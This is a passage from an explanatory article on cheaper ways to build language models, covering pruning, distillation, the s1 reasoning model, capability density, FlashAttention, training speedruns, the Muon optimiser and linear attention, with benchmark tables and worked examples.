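A GPU normally multiplies by zero just as it does by any other number, so scattered zeros save no arithmetic. They can save memory if the software stores only the remaining weights, plus one bit per position to mark where they belong. With half the weights gone and the rest at 4 bits, this takes 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits per original weight. OPT-175B compressed this way had a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 8.68 when GPTQ quantised all the weights to 3 bits.

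Nvidia's GPUs since the A100 can skip zeros if they follow a strict pattern, called 2:4, with two zeros in every four consecutive weights. The pattern often forces the algorithm to remove important weights, as the perplexities measured by Sun and colleagues show:

| Method | LLaMA-7B, any half | LLaMA-7B, 2:4 | LLaMA-65B, any half | LLaMA-65B, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 17.29 | 42.13 | 5.90 | 7.11 |
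| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 11.00 | 4.57 | 6.28 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 11.53 | 4.57 | 6.25 |
| Original model | 5.68 | – | 3.56 | – |

In return, matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B ran about 1.6 times faster. LLaMA-7B as a whole ran only 1.24 times faster, because running it also involves other operations.

Someone who needs a small model may do better to download one than to prune a larger one. LLaMA-13B pruned to the 2:4 pattern averaged 52.3% on the seven tests, while the unpruned LLaMA-7B, which has about as many nonzero weights, averaged 60.0%. When the zeros were scattered instead, these two models scored nearly the same, and a pruned LLaMA-65B slightly outscored the unpruned 30-billion-parameter model.

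Further training recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Twelve hours of LoRA fine-tuning on one GPU raised the 2:4 version of LLaMA-7B from 48.5% to 54.5%, and three days of full fine-tuning on four GPUs raised it to 56.2%.

### Removing whole layers and heads

Structured pruning removes entire layers, attention heads or vector dimensions. This leaves a smaller, ordinary transformer that runs faster on any hardware. It damages the model more than removing individual weights does, so the model needs substantial retraining.

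Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, a project led from Princeton, cut LLaMA2-7B down to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters:

1. Choose a target shape, such as the number of layers and heads, by copying an existing model of the desired size.
2. Multiply the output of every layer, head and vector position by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. Train the masks together with the weights on 0.4 billion tokens, with a penalty that grows as the number of surviving parts departs from the target.
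3. Keep the parts with the highest masks and delete the rest.
4. Continue pre-training the smaller model on 50 billion tokens.

The pruned models retained knowledge of some kinds of text better than others, recovering quickly on computer code but slowly on general web text. Xia and colleagues used a scaling law to predict the loss that a new model of the same size would reach on each kind of text. During training, they repeatedly multiplied each kind's share of the data by e^Δ, where Δ is how far the model's loss exceeded that prediction. The share of one large web collection rose from 15% to 49%.

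Over 11 tests, the larger Sheared-LLaMA narrowly beat models of similar size that their developers had trained from scratch on far more text:

| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 50 billion, after pruning | 56.7% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 | 1 trillion | 55.7% |
| INCITE-Base-3B | 800 billion | 54.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 billion | 52.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, the source model | 2 trillion | 64.6% |

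At the speed Xia and colleagues reported, the final step took about seven and a half days on 16 GPUs. It would take about a month on four of the same GPUs, which many university groups could manage.

Xia and colleagues report that their method used 3% of the compute needed to train a comparable model from scratch, but this excludes the compute used to train the source model. By the 6ND rule, retraining the pruned model took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, while Meta had used about 8 × 10^22 to train LLaMA2-7B, a hundred times as much. The pruned model also lost abilities, which is not apparent from its average score. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 26.4%, close to guessing, compared with 46.6% for LLaMA2-7B. The other small models in the comparison did no better.

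Later projects combined structured pruning with distillation. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and 3B from Llama-3.1-8B in this way, according to *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) did the same for a Polish-language model. Llama-3.2-1B took about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 60 times the compute used to retrain Princeton's larger Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

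In distillation, the teacher and the student read the same text, and training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. The usual loss is

L = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

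The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text itself. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat":

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Effect of ordinary training | Effect of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.8 | Raises it | Lowers it |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.1 | Lowers it | Raises it |
| floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | Lowers it | Little change |

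Ordinary training further raises the probability that the student assigns to "mat", because that is the word in the training text. Distillation also trains the student to assign some probability to "sofa", a reasonable alternative.

In distillation, the teacher has to process every training token, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If LLaMA2-7B had served as the teacher for Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, the extra compute would have been over 80% of what the student needed. For this reason, Xia and colleagues considered distillation during pre-training a less efficient use of compute than pruning and further training. Researchers also use distillation to change trained models in other ways, such as replacing ordinary attention with linear attention.

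Matching probabilities in this way requires the teacher's full output and, in the simplest case, a vocabulary shared by both models. Companies that sell access to a model generally don't provide all its probabilities. A group can instead generate answers with the teacher and train the student on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This is also called distillation, but the student is trained only on the token that the teacher produced at each position. An advantage is that the teacher needs to generate each answer only once, and other groups can reuse the text.

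Text generated by a teacher model can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. Nature Asia's *LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026) summarises experiments in which student models picked up simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, from a teacher's data. This happened when the teacher and student were the same underlying model, and the researchers don't know the mechanism.

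Both forms of distillation have a weakness if the student trains only on text that others wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its own mistakes, and it may never have practised recovering from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by training on the student's own output:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes its own probabilities at every position.
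3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

On-policy distillation corrects the student model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a model often learns only whether its final answer was right. But the teacher must be available throughout training, and each token takes about eight operations for each student parameter and two for each teacher parameter. For a 3-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, that is about 84 billion operations per token, compared with 18 billion for ordinary training on existing text.

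### A reasoning model from 1,000 examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations, trained their model s1 on a teacher's text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions by the teacher, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Gemini answer all of them. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could already answer. They then drew questions across 50 subject areas from the remaining 24,496, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours.

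They also controlled how long the model reasoned. When it tried to finish, the software could block the end of the reasoning and add the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. They called this budget forcing. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
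| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

s1 went from 8 correct answers to 17 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. It remained well behind o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

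Much of the ability was probably in Qwen2.5 already. It solved 84% of MATH-500 before the extra training, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the 1,000 examples only activated reasoning the model had learned in pre-training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Two other findings fit this explanation. Only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the training set were correct, so the student can't have benefited mainly from their answers. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, but the resulting model solved only one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000.

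This explanation may be incomplete. Taking the most common of up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model didn't match s1's performance, so the training did more than make existing answers more consistent. DeepSeek's model, trained on 800 times as many examples, did much better on AIME, although it also had a stronger teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues later switched to the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, for an improved version called s1.1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

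The 7 GPU-hours exclude the compute Gemini used on the 59,029 questions and, above all, the pre-training of Qwen. By the 6ND rule, pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, or roughly 135,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Qwen was pre-trained on trillions of tokens.

### Do students copy style or ability?

Two years before s1, researchers at Berkeley warned against expecting much from this approach. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested open models fine-tuned on the output of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The fine-tuned models became better at following instructions and sounded more like the proprietary ones, but improved little in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Human raters often missed the difference. The paper concluded that open models needed better pre-training more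 than imitation.

The finding casts doubt on chatbot scores from that time, including those of QLoRA's Guanaco, because a judge such as GPT-4 may give higher scores to answers written in a convincing style. Style helps less on AIME and MATH-500, because each problem has a definite answer.

The s1 results on those tests clearly contradict the claim that imitation can't improve problem solving. Its examples included the teacher's full reasoning, so the student could learn how to work through a problem and not just the tone of a finished answer. It also started from a much stronger model than the LLaMA models of 2023. The Berkeley paper had predicted that imitation would work between groups with equally good base models, at least for a model's manner and behaviour.

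The objection still holds for knowledge, because a thousand solutions can't supply the many facts that a small model didn't learn in pre-training. s1 gained less on GPQA Diamond than on AIME. A university group can therefore use imitation to get better performance from a good base model, but it still needs someone to provide that model.

### How fast small models catch up

Xiao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, tried to measure how quickly small models catch up with older, larger ones. They defined a model's capability density as

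density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. To estimate it, researchers trained reference models of 5 to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on benchmark answers. They then used larger finished models to relate that loss to benchmark scores. This let them work backwards from any other model's scores to the size of an equivalent reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Density is a model's effective size divided by its actual size, so a 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 would perform like a 27-billion-parameter reference model.

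Xiao and colleagues compared 29 open-weight models released since early 2023 and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The researchers called this trend the densing law in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Tsinghua University notes that the team also develops the MiniCPM models, so the comparison included some of its own work.

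The measurement depends on five well-known benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. If developers train on text that resembles the test questions, scores rise without a matching improvement in ability. If this became more common after 2023, it would make density appear to grow faster than it did. Xiao and colleagues left out models with chat training to limit the problem, but acknowledged that many developers already add chat data during pre-training. They left the resulting error for future work.

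A denser model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Of the pruned or distilled models they examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. Llama-3.2-1B and 3B were less dense than Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because they had too little training after compression.

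More recent comparisons suggest large but slower gains. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. This tenfold reduction in three years means the required size halved about every 11 months. If it had halved every 3.3 months, it would have fallen nearly 2,000-fold, to under 40 million parameters. The true halving time could be shorter than 11 months if even smaller models reach the same score.

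Small models have come especially far in mathematics. Before quantisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that Lotfi and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 85.6% on MATH-500, slightly more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model from which s1 was made. The smaller model reasoned at length, so it saved less compute than the difference in size suggests. In Alimaskina and colleagues' tests, the unquantised 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored within a point of the 32-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, so the benchmark is now too easy to show much difference between them.

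Factual knowledge hasn't followed the same trend. A model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, according to research Li cites. Storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, even if the model can already narrow it down to the last five centuries. Better training can improve a model's reasoning, but the model still can't work out an arbitrary date it never stored.

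Li tested this with 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Among 100 open-weight models, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, to within the margin of error. Benjamin and Lawrence re-examined the study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that a scoring error had greatly inflated Li's size estimates for closed models. But the result about newer models held in every variation they tried. They regard the densing law paper as "very suspect" too, but point out that a lack of progress on obscure facts doesn't refute it for other abilities.

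## Training from scratch on a few GPUs

Quantisation, pruning and distillation start with a model that someone else has trained. Groups that train their own models have to get more out of each GPU-hour. They can run the same calculation faster, change the model and training recipe so that the model learns more from each token, or change the optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. Faster code has given the most dependable gains. The gains claimed for new optimisers have often shrunk when other researchers repeated the tests.

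### Attention without the large table

During training, a model computes attention for all the tokens of a text at once, so each head needs a table of N × N scores for a text of N tokens. For 1,024 tokens, the table has about a million entries and takes 2 MB at 16 bits. GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 16 heads in each layer, so a batch of 64 texts produces 1,024 tables per layer, or 2.1 GB.

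An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of main memory, which it can read at 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 KB of on-chip memory, and these memories are about ten times as fast. Standard attention code spends most of its time moving data, because it writes the table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the result, and reads that again to average the values.

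Researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations, but many of these methods saved no time in practice because they didn't reduce the memory traffic. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, a Stanford project, kept the exact calculation and changed its order:

1. Divide the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into on-chip memory.
2. Load one block of keys and values, then go through the blocks of queries one at a time.
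3. For each pair of blocks, compute the scores on the chip, use them to update a running result for each query, and discard them.
4. Write the running results to main memory and continue with the next block of keys and values.

The softmax makes this difficult, because each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ − m) / ℓ, with ℓ = Σ e^(sⱼ − m)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, m is the highest score and ℓ is the sum over all tokens. Subtracting m leaves the weights unchanged but stops the exponentials from growing too large for the number format.

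A block contains only some of the scores, so its highest score may not be the highest overall. For each query, FlashAttention keeps a running sum and the highest score so far, m. When a later block contains a higher score, FlashAttention multiplies the earlier totals by e^(old m − new m), which makes them what they would have been if it had used the new maximum from the start.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 4 and 3, and the tokens have values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 (real values are vectors). Split into two blocks, the calculation is:

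| Block | Highest score | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36 |
| Scores 4 and 3 | 4 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 30 + 0.368 × 40 = 44.72 |
| Combined | 4 | 0.135 × 1.368 + 1.368 = 1.553 | 0.135 × 17.36 + 44.72 = 47.06 |

The factor 0.135 is e^(2 − 4). The output is 47.06/1.553 ≈ 30.3, exactly what a softmax over all four scores gives.

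The backward calculation normally needs the table again. FlashAttention saves only the output, the highest score and the sum for each query, and recomputes the scores block by block. Recomputing activations usually saves memory at the price of a slower run, but here it saves time as well. For attention in GPT-2 medium, forward and backward together, Dao and colleagues measured:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
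|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Traffic to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

The method does 13% more arithmetic but runs almost six times as fast. The extra memory it needs grows with the text length, N, instead of N². The arithmetic still grows with N², so very long texts still require a lot of computation.

### Measured speed-ups and the advantage of being exact

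Attention is only one part of training, so FlashAttention sped up complete runs less than it sped up attention itself. Training GPT-2 small on eight A100s took 9.5 days with Hugging Face's code, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was thus 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's code and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. The gain was smaller over Nvidia's record-setting code for BERT, where FlashAttention reduced the training time from 20.0 minutes to 17.4 with texts of 512 tokens.

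The group also used the savings to train on longer texts. GPT-2 small with 4,096 tokens of context took 3.6 days to train, less than Megatron-LM needed for 1,024 tokens, and reached a perplexity of 17.5, compared with 18.2 for Megatron-LM.

A new architecture or optimiser might work in small models but fail in large ones, so its inventors need large runs to convince others. Exact methods such as FlashAttention avoid this problem. FlashAttention produces the same numbers as standard attention, apart from rounding, so a model trained with it should turn out the same. Testing it therefore requires only enough forward and backward passes to check the output and measure the speed.

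In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that nine had taken negligible compute to develop. Some of these still needed many GPUs for a short time. ZeRO, for example, required hardware about as fast as 160 A100s combined. Barnett estimates that developing FlashAttention, which included training several models to demonstrate it, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Four A100s would take about 15 days to do that much computation at the speed assumed in earlier examples.

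Developing FlashAttention took programming skill more than compute. Each variant of attention requires new low-level GPU code, which may not carry over to the next generation of chips. FlashAttention-2 later improved the code by dividing the work better among a chip's processors, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods.

### One GPU for a day, or 100 million words

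Other researchers fixed the budget and asked how good a model they could train within it. In Cramming, Geiping and Goldstein of the University of Maryland gave themselves one ordinary GPU for one day. They trained BERT-type models, which learn by filling in missing words, and scored them on GLUE after brief fine-tuning. The rules banned any use of existing trained models. Time spent choosing and filtering the training text didn't count towards the day.

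Geiping and Goldstein examined nearly every part of the training recipe and found that a model's progress per update depended mostly on its size and hardly at all on its shape. The changes that helped were therefore ones that let the GPU process more text without shrinking the model, such as removing minor terms from the layers. They also removed text that the tokeniser compressed poorly, and set the learning rate to fall over exactly one day. The result came close to the original BERT on GLUE. But performance still followed the scaling laws known from large runs, so no redesign made up for the limited compute.

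The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest since 2023, limits training text rather than training time. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words, because a child hears fewer than that by early adolescence. A smaller track allows 10 million. The 2023 winners built on LTG-BERT, an architecture from the University of Oslo, and their models scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried training on easier text first, but this mostly failed.

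A limit on words does not limit compute, because entrants can train a model on the same words many times. After the second contest, the organisers found a strong relationship between entrants' compute use and their scores. The third contest allowed at most ten passes through the text.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known contest fixes the result and the hardware and measures the time. The NanoGPT speedrun asks for the fastest way to train a language model on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 on web text. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached that loss in 45 minutes with a reproduction of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, turned this into an open competition with few rules:

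- Entrants may not change the training or test text, or the order in which it arrives.
- They must repeat the run often enough to show, at a significance level of 1%, that its average loss meets the target.
- They may not use certain compiler settings that save seconds of training but add many minutes of preparation.

Everything else can be changed. The timed period excludes compiling the code, which took about five minutes in early 2025, while the run itself took three.

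Jordan's list and a later one by Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, give the history of the record. The largest steps in it were:

| Date | Main changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate and position encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min |
| October 2024 | Newer activation function, normalised queries and keys, different starting weights | 22.3 min | 15.2 min |
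| November 2024 | Extra connections that skip layers | 10.8 min | 8.2 min |
| November 2024 | Faster attention code with a longer context | 7.2 min | 5.0 min |
| 2026 | More 8-bit arithmetic, fewer layers, a large table of word sequences | 67.6 s | 39.9 s |
| October 2026 | Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 s | 6.7 s |

Dozens of small steps came between the big ones, and most of them cut the time by less than 4%. Some took little invention, such as an upgrade of PyTorch, the standard machine learning library, which saved about a minute in October 2024.

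Most of the gain came from learning more per token. The three-minute record run was 15 times faster than the original and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. An analysis titled *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record, and found that it fell about as fast as the training time. Engineering mattered more in some periods than in others. The estimates in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* add up to about 19 seconds saved by changes to the model and its training, and 9 seconds by faster code.

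The latest record makes it less clear what the contest measures. The CPUs in the machine had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens followed each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that appear only a few times in that text, such as excerpts from *Moby-Dick*, its loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. But most of the overall improvement comes from more ordinary phrases.

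The hinted model meets the target fairly, because the contest only requires valid probabilities for the next token. But a small network with a large lookup table isn't the same as a better network. Large models already store many common phrases, so the same hints might help them much less.

### Do speedrun gains carry over?

Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. He tested the October 2024 recipe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, while the small model was by then training more than three times as fast. This comparison is rough because the two figures are based on different measures.

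Karpathy later adopted many of the speedrun's changes in nanochat, his own training code. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, in three hours for $73 (Willison, 2026). Newer and cheaper chips account for part of this 600-fold reduction in cost.

Others have built on nanochat. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project that trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65 billion tokens, using eight rented B200 GPUs for 43 hours. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. The run took 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, enough to occupy four A100s for 36 days. Training Llama-3.2-1B took 36 times as much compute.

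The contest format has also spread to models that fit on one GPU. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), contestants cut the time to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data from 74 minutes to 55 seconds on a single L40S. The final run used 3,648 artificial datasets, down from 80,576.

In a similar contest for models of relational databases, runs soon became too short to distinguish a better training method from a slightly worse one. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a drop from 41 minutes to 5 minutes on one H200. The record run passed the target at its first scheduled check, after 100 updates, while the learning rate was still rising to its planned peak. Checking took up 60% of the measured time.

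### Muon

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. It divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Muon, the optimiser that entered the speedrun in October 2024, instead updates each matrix of weights as a whole.

Any matrix of updates G can be written as

G = USVᵀ

where the columns of U and V are directions and the diagonal matrix S holds the strength of the update in each. A few strong directions can dominate an update. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which has the same directions but gives all of them a strength of one. A square matrix with this property is called orthogonal.

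Computing U and V directly would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few multiplications:

1. Update a running average of the gradient, and call it G.
2. Divide G by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Call the result X.
3. Compute A = XXᵀ and replace X with 3.4445X + (−4.7750A + 2.0315A²)X. Do this five times.
4. Multiply X by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

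Each round of the third step leaves the directions alone and changes every strength s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For an update with two directions, one ten times as strong as the other, the strengths develop as follows:

| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
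| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

Jordan chose these coefficients because they raise small strengths quickly. Unlike some other coefficients, they don't make the strengths converge to exactly one, but Jordan found that strengths between about 0.7 and 1.1 worked well enough.

Muon stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves 4 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter. It applies only to the matrices inside the network, so the token embeddings and the output layer still need another optimiser.

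The proportion of extra arithmetic Muon adds depends on the batch size. For a square matrix with n rows, the five rounds take about 30n³ operations per update, while training takes 6n² per token. With B tokens per update, Muon therefore increases the work by a fraction of about 5n/B. In the speedrun, where n was 768 and B about 524,000, the increase is 0.7%, consistent with the overhead of less than 2% that Jordan reports. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and only 32,000 tokens per update, it would be 32%. *Turbo-Muon* (2025), which proposes a version of the iteration that needs less computation, used a batch of about that size per GPU to make the overhead easier to see. A group with few GPUs can avoid most of this overhead by accumulating gradients from more text before each update.

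### From a hobby contest to large models

Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, worked out many of Muon's details in his own earlier contest to train small image classifiers quickly. The idea of using this kind of iteration came from a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse of MIT, who were studying an older optimiser, Shampoo. Bernstein sent Jordan the draft, and both are named on the speedrun record that introduced Muon.

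In the speedrun, Muon needed about two thirds as much text as Adam to reach the same loss. The Chinese company Moonshot then used a variant to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and kept Muon for Kimi K3. A leading laboratory's choice of Muon for an expensive run is good evidence that it works at scale, but weaker evidence that it works better than AdamW, because a single run provides no comparison with the same model trained using another optimiser.

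### Optimisers under fair tuning

Muon is one of many optimisers whose inventors claim that it trains models faster than AdamW, often twice as fast. In the Stanford study *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the AdamW runs in these comparisons were badly tuned. Many papers had used GPT-3's settings. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore appear to double the speed of training.

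Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends. For each optimiser they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They repeated this for several combinations of model size and amount of training text, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest models.

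To express a difference in loss as a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where D is the number of tokens and α, B and β are fitted constants. If another optimiser reached a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve showed that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up was 1.3.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best three, Muon, Soap and Kron, all treat weights as matrices. Their speedup was largest in the 130-million-parameter model, and fell to about 1.3 times in the middle sizes and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size it had no visible effect on benchmarks, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0% after 193 billion tokens.

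A 1.1-fold speed-up measured in tokens may disappear in practice, since Wen and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 10% per update for well-written versions of these optimisers. Their scaling law predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction is extrapolated from 16 runs of at most 1.2 billion parameters, and it seems at odds with Moonshot's choice of Muon for a far larger model.

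The study also found that the ranking of optimisers changed with the amount of training text. Muon was best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Rankings could also reverse late in a run, when the learning rate fell, so comparing optimisers on half-trained models can give the wrong ranking.

In a similar comparison at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues also found optimisers that beat AdamW, but ranked them differently. Mars and AdEMAMix, two optimisers that average out noise in the gradients, outperformed Muon in their tests. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size. Semenov's group worked with one to eight H100s and used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens for its most carefully tuned models. Wen's group at Stanford used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, on chips equivalent to about 12 H100s. Small batches give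 noisier gradients, which favours optimisers that reduce noise. If this explanation is right, an optimiser that works well for a company with thousands of GPUs may not be the best choice for a laboratory with four.

Testing an optimiser fairly takes a lot of compute. The 193-billion-token run took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, which would take four A100s more than a month, and a proper search for good settings needs dozens of smaller runs. Google donated the chips for the Stanford study through a research programme. A small group that invents an optimiser may be unable to test it this thoroughly, which helps to explain why so many inflated claims were published.

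Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues added the main changes since the LSTM to one small model, the combined gain was 7.9-fold, whereas the product of the individual gains was 21.7. A speedrun avoids this overestimate because each new record has to improve on a recipe that already contains the earlier changes.

### Searching for records with AI agents

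In February 2026, an AI system called *Aster* (2026) cut the main speedrun record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting GPU code. This was the third AI contribution to the record, after those of Hiverge and Locus, and each reduced the time by less than 2%.

A separate track of the contest tests optimisers more directly. It counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser, the schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings. In May, the company Prime Intellect let two AI coding agents work on it for two weeks. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

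The agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours on H200s, and found a saving of 2%. A run took less than an hour and a half of GPU time on average, which any university group could easily manage, but the whole search would have occupied four H200s for nearly five months.

Newer models have since done better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models. In the best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days. The human record had also improved. Prime Intellect says Fable 5's run closed 82% of the gap to that record, which implies a record of about 2,600 steps.

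## Architectures with a fixed-size memory

FlashAttention made attention faster, but the number of comparisons between tokens still grows with the square of the text's length, and the key-value cache still grows with every token. Since 2020, university researchers have developed layers that replace the cache with a fixed-size memory. These layers now match ordinary attention on many short language tests and run much faster on long texts. They are worse at recalling exact details, so recent large models that use them usually keep ordinary attention in some layers.

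### Turning the cache into a matrix

Ordinary attention weights each earlier value by the exponential of a score, which depends on the query and the key together. The model therefore can't merge old tokens into a summary before it knows the query. In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues got around this by replacing the exponential with φ(k)ᵀφ(q), where φ is a function that transforms each vector separately. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, a comparison from ETH Zurich, retrace the derivation. Let k and q stand for the transformed vectors, and leave out the division that makes the weights sum to one. The output for token t is then

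v₁(k₁ᵀq_t) + … + v_t(k_tᵀq_t) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ) q_t

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query. The model can store it as a single matrix S, add one term for each new token and discard that token's key and value:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Each entry of v_t k_tᵀ is the product of one number from the value and one from the key. To read the memory, the model multiplies S_t by the query. The total work now grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is why the method is called linear attention.

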